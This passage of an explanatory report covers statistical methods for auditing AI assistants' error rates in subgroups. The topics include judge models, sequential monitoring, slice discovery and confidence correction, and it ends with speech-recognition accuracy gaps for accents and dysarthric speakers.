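### Using a model to judge more answers

Human review is slow, so operators may want a second language model to judge the assistant's answers. Such a judge can check all 100,000, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines its verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version for estimating a rate:

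estimated rate = judge's rate on the large sample − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the cases that people also checked.

Suppose the judge marks 21% of the 2,000 answers to atypical users as wrong. People also check 250 of those answers and mark 30% of them as wrong, while the judge marks 20%. Adding this 10-point difference to the judge's 21% gives an estimated error rate of 31% for all 2,000 answers.

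The correction has to come from the same subgroup as the estimate. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, point out that a judge may be reliable on some kinds of question and poor on others. For example, a correct answer may be easy to confirm, while a wrong one is hard to refute because a search finds nothing relevant. They therefore estimate a separate correction for each stratum.

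The next table shows how a single correction could go wrong if the judge is accurate for typical users but misses most errors for atypical ones. It leaves out sampling error.

| | Typical | Atypical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 3% | 30% | 3.54% |
| Judge's estimate | 3% | 10% | 3.14% |
| After one correction for everyone | 3.4% | 10.4% | 3.54% |
| After a separate correction for each group | 3% | 30% | 3.54% |

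A single correction gets the overall rate exactly right and leaves the atypical rate almost 20 points too low.

This kind of leniency is plausible because the judge is also a language model. If both models are missing the same unusual rule, the judge will approve the wrong answer. The differences between languages described earlier could also affect a judge. Judges often disagree with people even on general tasks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 as a judge and found that it matched human preferences between two responses only 68.34% of the time. Those preferences depend on taste as much as accuracy, so a judge might do better at checking facts against a rulebook.

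How much human work a judge saves depends on how often it is wrong. The uncertainty in the corrected estimate is roughly

variance = variance of judge's verdicts / N + variance of (judge's verdict − human verdict) / n,

where N is the number of cases the judge checks and n is the number people check. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong answers to atypical users and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones. With N = 2,000 and n = 250, the margin falls from 5.7 points to 4.9, which is worth about 85 extra human reviews. If the judge catches only 20% of the wrong answers, the margin rises to 6.7 points, so the operator would do better to ignore it. Fisch and colleagues use a refinement that gives the judge less weight where it is less informative, but estimating the right weight also takes human labels.

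A simpler method may capture most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested ways of combining judges with human reviews on three collections of human preferences and on the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They sorted answers into ten bins by the judge's score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human verdicts. Adding the best fixed linear correction for the judge's errors reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in their main comparisons.

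Assigning more reviews to cases where the judge seemed uncertain sometimes helped, but it could also increase the error, because human verdicts varied on some answers that the judge scored confidently. This is a particular risk for atypical users, because an operator that trusts the judge's confidence will send few reviewers to cases where the judge is wrong but gives a confident score. Liu and colleagues measured averages for whole collections and typically had human verdicts on a quarter of the cases. An operator with a small subgroup will have fewer labels and needs to check whether the judge helps at all in that subgroup.

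### Watching the error rate over time

A single audit can't show how the error rate changes after the rules change or a supplier updates the model. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies on running AI systems responsibly and note that accuracy can decline while technical measures such as memory use stay normal. Operators therefore need a steady supply of new labels. Many of the reviewed studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic use.

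Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If staff run a separate test each week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Staff who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, suit this situation better. Staff start with a score of 1. After each reviewed case, they multiply the score by

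chance of this verdict at the alarming rate / chance of this verdict at the current rate.

Suppose the error rate for atypical users is 30% and the operator wants to know if it rises to 50%. Staff keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, for each wrong answer and by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, for each right answer. They raise the alarm if the score reaches 20. As long as the true rate stays at 30%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often staff check it.

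If the rate jumps to 50% at the start of the test, the alarm comes after about 35 reviewed cases on average. An operator that reviews 250 atypical cases a month would notice in about four days. An operator that reviews only the ten or so atypical cases in a monthly random sample of 500 would take three and a half months, during which the assistant would give atypical users about 1,400 more wrong answers than it would have at the old rate.

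A long period of good results can push the score far below 1, which delays the alarm if the assistant later gets worse. Staff can restart the test after every update, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Monitoring many subgroups also adds chances of a false alarm. With 20 groups, staff could raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 400 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, but they would then need about 70 cases instead of 35 to detect the same rise in the error rate.

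Labels may also arrive late. A reviewer can check a tax rule in minutes, but it may take months to learn whether a benefit claim succeeded, and complicated cases usually take longest. Suppose staff audit 100 answers. They finish 80 simple cases within a week and find 2 errors, then finish the other 20 after two months and find 8. The measured error rate is 2.5% after the first week and 10% once every case is finished. Staff should group cases by the date of the answer and report how many are still open. A judge's verdicts arrive sooner, so they can give an early warning, but the correction for the judge's errors may no longer hold after an update.

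Utah's pilots also require companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then cannot prescribe without prior approval until the problem is resolved. This is faster than auditing a sample, but someone has to notice the harm and connect it to the AI.

### When the reviewers are wrong

Reviewers sometimes pass a wrong answer or reject a right one. If they catch a share s of the wrong answers and wrongly reject a share f of the right ones, the audit will report

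reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

If the true error rate is 3% for typical users and 30% for atypical users, reviewers who catch 80% of wrong answers and reject 2% of right ones will report rates of 4.3% and 25.4%. If the reviewers don't know the unusual rules and catch only half of the errors for atypical users, the reported rate for that group falls to 16.4%. The audit would then understate the gap between the groups by more than half.

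If the operator knows s and f, it can work backwards:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

To estimate how often reviewers make mistakes, a deployer can have specialists recheck some of the reviewed cases in each group, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the assistant, because both may have made the same mistake. In the first phase of the Doctronic pilot, cases where the AI and the physician disagree get further analysis, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter mentions no such step for cases where they agree. It was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board, who had asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

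In early data from that pilot, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board. This is encouraging and suggests that the AI's decisions are about as conventional as a physician's, but it doesn't show whether those decisions are right or whether agreement was lower for unusual patients.

Reviewers may also defer to an answer they have already seen. An operator can reduce this risk by having them decide the case before they see the assistant's answer. A second reviewer also helps, but less if both have the same gap in knowledge, since they will then miss the same errors.

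### Cost and privacy

Audits take time that staff could spend helping users. At 30 minutes each, 500 reviews a month would take 250 hours, the work of nearly two full-time staff. But the errors may be a greater burden. If an escalation counts as one unit of burden, a review as three and the harm from a wrong answer as 20, the audit adds 1,500 units a month. As calculated earlier, escalating the 2,000 atypical cases instead of answering them would reduce the total by about 10,000 units a month, assuming the operator can recognise those cases and has the staff to take them.

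An operator that can't review 500 cases can still learn a lot from 30 if they all come from the group it is worried about. If that group's error rate is 30%, staff would find about nine wrong answers, and the margin of ±16 points would be narrow enough to show that the rate is far above the 3% for typical users. Small services are at a disadvantage because the required sample size depends little on how many people they serve. Agencies that use the same assistant could share their results if the same rules apply to their users.

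Privacy is a harder objection, since people may have told the assistant about an illness or a debt without expecting anyone to read it. One answer is to remove names and other identifying details before outsiders see the records. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla share user data with state-vetted auditors, provided that individual records for external validation are de-identified. The agreement also bars the company from selling user data.

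Removing names protects atypical users less well than others. In the English hospital data described earlier, each combination of conditions had only about 42 patients on average, so adding an age and a town might be enough to identify someone. Outside auditors also can't ask a user about a missing fact if the records are de-identified. The operator's own advisers could call the user instead, since they would have heard the same details if the user had phoned. Outside auditors could then examine the remaining records on a secure system without taking copies.

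Asking everyone for permission in advance would respect their wishes, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. If second-language speakers refuse more often because they don't understand the request, the audit will again include too few of them. The operator can limit this by translating the request and publishing each group's refusal rate. It can also ask only the people in the sample about disability or language, so that it doesn't collect these sensitive details from all 100,000.

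## Finding failing groups that nobody named in advance

An audit can oversample only the groups that someone thought to list, such as second-language speakers. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for comparing language models, starts from the problem that developers often can't tell beforehand which groups will matter. Researchers have tried to find unlisted groups by flagging unusual cases, by estimating accuracy from a model's confidence, and by searching checked answers for clusters of errors.

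### Flagging unusual cases

A distance score measures how far a new case lies from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe how this works for a classifier:

1. Run the training cases through the model and record their features, the numbers it computes just before choosing an answer.
2. For each possible answer, calculate the average features and how much they vary.
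3. Measure how far the new case's features are from the nearest average, and flag the case if the distance is above a cut-off.

If the features vary independently, the distance is

distance² = sum over features of (value − average)² / variance.

Distance scores can miss unfamiliar inputs because a model learns only the features that help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a small model on photos of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score separated the dogs from the familiar photos with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the model's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats. In larger models, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one kind of image made other kinds harder to detect.

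Density scores, such as the atypicality score in the first section, use the probability of a case instead of its distance. They can fail too. Li and colleagues cite studies in which image-generating models gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones.

Guérin and colleagues showed that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would miss many wrong answers. The 62-year-old woman who asked about food assistance sent a message much like thousands of others, so neither score would flag it. A message in an uncommon dialect might get a high score even if the assistant answers it correctly.

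### Comparing this month's users with the original ones

Operators can also compare whole populations. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose this for clinical AI. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Their proposal covers models that predict diagnoses or risks and leaves out language models, but an assistant's operator could follow the same steps:

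1. Test whether recent cases differ from the original ones.
2. If they do, check a sample of recent answers and test whether accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin.
3. If it has, search for the subgroup, above some minimum size, in which accuracy fell most.

Dolin and colleagues say the last step remains an open problem. Comparing the cases is easier because it needs no labels. One common method trains a classifier on part of the old and new cases to predict which set a case came from. If its predictions on the remaining cases are better than chance, the population has changed.

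Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried this on 130,486 retinal images from people with diabetes. They simulated hospitals that saw only one kind of patient. With 500 training images and 500 test images, the classifier always detected a switch to patients with other eye diseases. Even with 30,000 training images, the test detected a switch to all-female patients just 79% of the time.

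A population test can't detect a minority whose share stays the same. In an earlier version of this work, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), Koch, Schürch and colleagues varied how common low-quality images were. When the share of these images didn't change, the test raised an alarm only about 5% of the time, the false alarm rate they had chosen. In the 2024 study, Native American patients made up 1% of both the training and test images. The diagnostic model caught only 50% of their cases that needed referral, compared with 79% for Indian patients. The 50% figure is rough because it comes from only 261 test images, but if it is right, the model could go on missing half of these cases without any change in the population for the test to detect.

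The same would happen in the running example if atypical users had a 30% error rate from the first day and always made up 2% of cases. The test would also miss a change in the law that alters the right answers but not the messages people send. But with 100,000 cases a month, it would probably raise an alarm at every tax deadline, whether or not the assistant was making more mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

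If an operator can't check enough new answers, it may try to estimate their accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, developed a simple method called average thresholded confidence:

1. Take labelled cases from the original population and calculate the error rate, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence score that exactly 10% of these cases fall below, say 0.7.
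3. Count how many new, unlabelled cases fall below 0.7. If 18% do, the estimated error rate is 18%.

The method assumes only that the number of cases below the threshold keeps matching the number of errors as the population changes, so those cases needn't be the errors themselves.

Every method needs an assumption of this kind. Garg and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the model, its accuracy on new cases can be calculated only if the old data and the new unlabelled cases together determine how the right answer depends on the case. If a benefits agency raises an income limit, the right answers to the same messages change, but any estimate based on the messages alone stays the same.

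The method worked well when the kinds of object in the photos stayed the same. On photos collected in a new way for ImageNet, a large image collection, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Garg and colleagues also tested models on kinds of animal or object missing from training, but from the same broad categories. The table compares the average error of the method's estimates, in percentage points, with the error from simply averaging the model's confidence.

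| Image collection | Thresholded confidence, familiar kinds | Thresholded confidence, new kinds | Average confidence, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 21.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 26.3 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 29.9 |

Thresholded confidence was still the better method, but it was least reliable for the cases that matter most here.

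The method can be badly wrong when the model is confident in its mistakes. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 3% of answers to typical users fall below it. Of the 2,000 answers to atypical users, 600 are wrong, but only 100 fall below the threshold because the model is confident about most of its mistakes. The method therefore estimates an error rate of 5% for atypical users instead of 30%. For all users together, it estimates 3.04% instead of 3.54%, which is close enough to look reassuring.

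The confidence of some recent models would give the method almost no useful signal. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on people's own devices and found that its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that almost every model was as confident in dangerous wrong answers as in correct ones.

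A second model may help. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) uses another model to read the answer and calculate how improbable each word is. This resembles the token score described earlier, except that the probabilities come from a model that didn't write the answer. It could expose a confident error that only the first model makes. But if both models associate messages like the 62-year-old woman's with "no", the second model will also give that answer a high probability, and the score won't flag the error.

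*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives a reason to prefer an independent judge. It tested a system that estimates confidence from the outcomes of similar past cases. When the model's own majority answer was treated as correct, the system stored confident failures as successes. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, confidence was 13 to 25 points higher than with true labels. Labels from a separate judge model that never saw the answer key matched the true verdict 91.1% of the time and worked almost as well as the true labels.

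### Searching checked answers for clusters of errors

An operator who has labels can look for failing groups directly. A broad category such as "collapsed lung" contains subsets that nobody recorded, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification. They compared three ways to find these subsets.

One way to find failing groups is to have an expert list and label subsets beforehand. For example, a hip fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in one uncommon location. This works only for subsets the expert thinks of. Another way is to read the errors and look for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains described in the first section.

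The remaining approach uses an algorithm to sort cases into clusters with similar features, then compares the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, clustering barely separated images with metal hardware from those without, since hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. The algorithm only grouped the images. The researchers counted drains because the radiologist had already noticed them, so even the chest X-ray result depended on human knowledge.

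*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies another obstacle. Developers train models to ignore differences that shouldn't affect the answer, such as how a machine took the image. If one of those differences causes errors anyway, the model's features may not contain enough information to reveal it.

Researchers call this kind of search slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding groups whose error rate exceeds the overall rate by a set margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret. The input is a fixed model and labelled cases it didn't train on, since a model may get nearly all its training cases right.

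In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) built a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate and tested it on 60,998 hospital stays. They then searched for groups on which it did badly, using 91 features from ordinary records, including illnesses, age and how the patient was admitted. The search first found the 10% of stays on which the model did worst, then looked for simple rules, with up to three features each, that described them.

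The faster search produced 13 groups. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 for the 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 groups involved more than one feature, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them. A slower search through all 34,716 groups with at most two features flagged 748, many of which contained nearly the same patients. In tests on artificial data with a planted failing group, the slower search found the group in about 95% of trials and the faster one in 83%.

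Neither search can find a group that is missing from the data. For an assistant, that includes people who gave up before asking a question and people whose records leave out the fact that makes their case atypical. A search through messages would never produce the rule "over 60 and above the gross limit" if nobody had mentioned their age.

### False alarms and missed groups

The more groups an operator tests, the more will look bad by chance. If it tests 200 groups at the 5% level and none has a real problem, the test will still flag about 10. If 10 of the 200 do have a real problem and the test detects 8 of them, it will also flag about 9.5 of the other 190, so more than half of the flagged groups will have no real problem.

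The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group has to pass at 0.025%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the group has no real problem) from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p-value at position r ≤ q × r / number of tests,

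and reports every group up to that position. Under suitable conditions, false alarms then make up at most a share q of the reported groups on average.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) examined Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to questions about long documents and found 20 properties, such as a high density of names, that seemed to change the error rate by at least ten points. Only one passed an uncorrected 5% significance test, and none passed after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For that one property, the difference in error rate was 36 points in the data where they found it and 5 points in data they had set aside.

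But corrections also make operators miss real failures in small groups. Suppose staff check ten answers to people in an unusual kind of household and find three errors. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of three or more errors would be about 0.28%. That is strong evidence if the operator tests only this group, but it is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for 200 groups.

Repantis and colleagues measured how often their procedure missed real patterns. With 55 to 80 cases for the search and about as many for the check, it confirmed a true 15-point difference in only 4% to 10% of simulations. Finding nothing in a sample of this size is therefore very weak evidence that every group is safe.

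Medical audits have the same difficulty even with much larger samples. In *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark of clinical risk models, 8,000 patients per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap in a fairness measure. But the median group had only 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) had enough data to adequately test 75% of groups defined by one characteristic, 31.3% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. So people who are atypical because of a rare combination of characteristics are the hardest to find by searching.

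### Names from a machine

A cluster of errors is more useful if staff know what its members have in common. Newer systems propose explanations in words, including LADDER and HiBug2, two 2025 systems cited by Repantis and colleagues. *EvalTree* (2025) sorts test questions into a tree of capabilities and reports the branches where a language model does badly. Scores were lower on these branches than on the weaknesses identified by the other methods in its comparison, which suggests that it finds real weak spots, at least on standard test questions.

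The name given to a failing group can be misleading even when the errors are real. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compared explanations for a group of misclassified photos of women. One automatic method gave the keyword "native" and another gave "man". An operator acting on either word could collect more data on the wrong people.

It's unclear how often groups named by a language model turn out to be real. The 20 properties in the long-document test came from the auditors, so their poor record doesn't answer that question. Still, a model that reads the errors and suggests 20 plausible explanations creates the same risk of chance findings. For image models, *GH-ESD* (2025) checks a proposed explanation by scoring how well each object fits it, then testing whether errors become more common as the score rises. An operator could do something similar with messages if it tested on fresh cases.

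### Correcting confidence for many groups at once

A search for failing groups can also repair the confidence scores. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Multiaccuracy*, describe a method that an operator could apply to the chance that an answer is right:

1. For each labelled case, subtract the verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the confidence.
2. Train a simple model to predict this difference from the features of the case.
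3. Where it predicts that confidence is too high, lower the confidence. Where it predicts the opposite, raise it.
4. Repeat until the simple model finds no more large differences.

If the assistant's average confidence is 97% for a group but only 70% of its answers to that group are right, the method lowers its confidence for the group by 27 points. A 95% threshold would then send many more of these cases to staff. Nobody has to name the group, as long as the simple model can pick it out. Kim and colleagues improved accuracy for groups such as Black women without giving the algorithm anyone's race or gender.

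Multiaccuracy requires average confidence to match accuracy within each group. Suppose half of a group's answers have 95% confidence and half have 55%, but 75% are right in both halves. The average confidence is also 75%, so the group satisfies multiaccuracy even though the 95% scores are 20 points too high. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out by requiring confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level within each group.

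Like the abstention method for overlapping groups described earlier, both protect small groups less well. The smaller a group's share of all cases, the larger the gap that can remain between confidence and accuracy for that group, and narrowing the gap takes more labels.

### When the operator doesn't know who its users are

Many operators don't record language, disability or ethnicity, so they can't compute error rates for these groups even with perfect labels. The categories they do record may not match the groups that the assistant fails. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures in medical imaging don't always match recorded categories, and proposes a way to find subgroups of images without them.

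One alternative is to infer the characteristic missing from the records, which can reveal large gaps between groups. The IRS doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

A filter that mislabels users can also make a gap look smaller. The filter in the previous section marked 3,000 answers as going to atypical users, was right about half of them and missed another 500 atypical users. The error rate would be 16.5% for the marked answers and 3.1% for the rest, a gap of 13 points when the true gap is 27. If the filter relies on clumsy English, it will also miss second-language speakers who write fluently, and their error rate may be different.

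Privacy is the main objection to collecting or inferring these details. A list of disabled claimants could leak, or another department could use it to look for fraud. People may object even more to a guess about their ethnicity or health, since they never agreed to reveal that information and can't easily correct a wrong guess.

An operator can reply that it may serve a group badly whether or not it records who belongs to that group, and that it can't find out without the data. The EU's AI Act partly accepts this argument by letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as limits on reuse. An operator could also have a separate body hold the data and return only error rates.

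Publishing error rates for small groups can expose individuals. Adding random noise to the counts reduces that risk, but noise that typically changes a count by 14 barely affects a count of 600 errors and makes a count of 3 meaningless. Protecting privacy in the smallest groups therefore makes failures harder to detect. It seems fair to let members of these groups, or organisations that represent them, help decide how to balance privacy against detection.

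### What advisers and advocates know

People who deal with the consequences of wrong advice have information that isn't in the assistant's records. A complaints worker hears what the user thought the answer meant. A caseworker sees the documents and learns how the claim ended. A charity adviser meets people who believed the assistant, never contacted the agency again and came in months later about unpaid rent. In Britain, the charity Child Poverty Action Group runs an Early Warning System that collects such cases from benefits advisers.

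Suppose a charity tells the operator that the assistant told several clients over 60 they earned too much for food assistance. These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the charity sees only people who come for help, but they give the operator a reason to ask about age. Among the people the assistant turned down for income, staff could pick ten at random who confirm that they are over 60 and check whether they qualify.

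If three of the ten answers were wrong, that would be the same 0.28% result as before. This time it would be strong evidence, because the operator tested one group that someone had named from separate cases, instead of picking the worst of 200. Human reports and statistical tests therefore work better together than alone.

Staff can also help sort errors that a search has already found. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that repeatedly picks an error and has a person judge whether it belongs to a particular group. On several groups of misjudged toxic comments, the method identified members with competitive accuracy using only 2% to 10% of the available answers. A caseworker could make the same kind of judgement about wrong benefit advice, where two messages that look unrelated may involve the same exception.

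Advocates are more likely to see people who live in places with advice centres and who speak a language the advisers speak, so an operator that relied on advocates alone would still miss some of the people who never complain. It could also ask interpreters, librarians and community nurses, who meet people that a benefits adviser may never see.

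## Speech recognition and speakers it was not built for

An operator can find a failing group only if someone can tell which answers were wrong. Checking advice is slow and expensive, but checking speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text, is much easier. A person can listen to a recording, write down what the speaker said and compare it word by word with the software's transcript. Researchers have therefore measured error rates for many accents and disabilities, and sometimes for individual speakers. Their results also matter for phone assistants, because an assistant that works from a wrong transcript will often give wrong advice.

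### One lost word

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words in the reference transcript.

Suppose a caller tells a benefits assistant, "I do not live with my husband", and the recogniser loses the "not". One word in seven is missing, so the word error rate (WER) is 14%. If the recogniser instead writes "I do not live with the husband", WER is also 14%, but only the first error could change the caller's entitlement.

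WER also penalises differences that don't matter. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, give the example of "20 percent environmental", which has a WER of 33% because the reference spells out "twenty". Scores that compare meaning can be too lenient on serious errors. One gave 0.84 out of 1 to "your your bullet" as a transcript of "you're a bully".

How much a wrong word matters depends on the task. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Apple's speech recognition on people who stutter. For those with a severe stutter, the word error rate averaged 49.2%, but the voice assistant misunderstood what the person wanted only 18.4% of the time. An assistant can often guess a request for a timer from half the words, but a description of someone's household is much harder to guess.

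### Gaps between groups of speakers

Much of the recent research builds on *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, which Koenecke, Nam and colleagues published in 2020. Five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when the researchers compared identical phrases, so vocabulary couldn't explain it.

Even when speakers say identical phrases, their microphones or background noise may differ. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by using recordings from a single project in the US Pacific Northwest, in which everyone read the same word list under the same conditions. Across four commercial systems tested in 2022, WER averaged 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American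 people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. The gap between Black and white speakers was smaller than in the 2020 study, and one system had none, but most still did worse for Black speakers. With only four speakers per group, the sizes of these gaps are rough estimates.

Confounding matters more to a researcher looking for the cause of transcription errors than to an operator. If callers from one group have worse phones, wrong transcripts harm them just as much as if their accent had caused the errors. But the operator still needs to know the cause to choose a remedy, because training the recogniser on more accents won't fix poor call audio.

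In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer systems close these gaps without special effort, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English.

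The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the best system for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap grew again with each of the latest releases. With 16 systems, a slow improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the gap may also have shrunk in some of the other six sets. Each gap is for the worst-recognized accent in its set, so it is larger than it would be for most accents.

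A newer system can be much less accurate for some speakers than the one before it. On one set of short English sentences, WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the system released before it. MMS was an attempt to cover many more languages, so few operators would have chosen it for English alone. But across all the cases in that set where a later system did worse than an earlier one, WER rose by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 points for mainstream American speakers. Developers may not notice such setbacks, since they considered a variety of accents in only 12 of the 61 evaluations they published for these systems.

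### When the gap and the ratio disagree

Many recent recognisers contain a large language model, which could plausibly cause more errors on unfamiliar speech by "correcting" it into standard English. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in nine models, using about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest WER in all nine, but the models built on large language models performed no less evenly across groups than others of similar accuracy. Their WER for the worst-served ethnic group was 2.3 to 3.7 times that for the best-served, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 times for three versions of OpenAI's Whisper.

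Whether a gap looks large depends on how one measures it. These are four of the nine models:

| | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (no language model) | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

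Qwen makes fewer word errors for Black speakers than the other three models do, although it looks the least fair by the ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates. Its ratio is high because it makes so few errors for white speakers. An operator that chose Whisper for its smaller gap would give both groups less accurate transcripts.

A ratio can also hide growing harm. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, reduced the computation needed to run a recogniser by removing layers from the part that processes sound, and retrained the recogniser after each cut.

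| Layers removed | Average WER | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points | 2.1 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.9 |

Removing eight layers nearly doubled the difference but barely changed the ratio. The first cut is a real example of the problem with averages described at the start. Average WER improved, but it clearly worsened for Black speakers, and only for them. That increase was less than a point and came from a single training run, so another run might differ.

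Each group's error rate is the most useful figure because it shows what people in that group experience. The difference and ratio between groups' error rates can help explain a change, but neither is a safe target by itself.

### Speech disabilities

The largest errors affect people with a speech disability. Dysarthria, which can result from cerebral palsy, a stroke or motor neurone disease, makes it hard to control the muscles used for speaking. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services in September 2025.

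| Dysarthria | Speakers | WER of the best service | WER of the worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Eight speakers are too few to estimate the error rate for people with dysarthria in general. Even among the four severe cases, WER averaged 49% for one person and 78% for another. But the difference between mild and severe cases is so large and so consistent across services that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A subgroup called "people with dysarthria" would combine people whom the best services transcribe almost perfectly with people who lose more than half their words.

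An operator could easily detect some of the failures. Two services returned nothing for 14 of the severe recordings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe the English word for word cut its WER on severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%, mostly by preventing these switches.

A recogniser can become much more accurate for a speaker when it is trained on recordings of their voice. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, trained Whisper large-v3 on a few hundred recordings of his own speech. Condado and Lobo report in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) that the word error rate on 100 new recordings fell from 30% to 12%. This would suit a service with accounts, where someone could record samples once and use them for every call, but it doesn't help an anonymous caller who phones a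 benefits office once.

### Cutting people off

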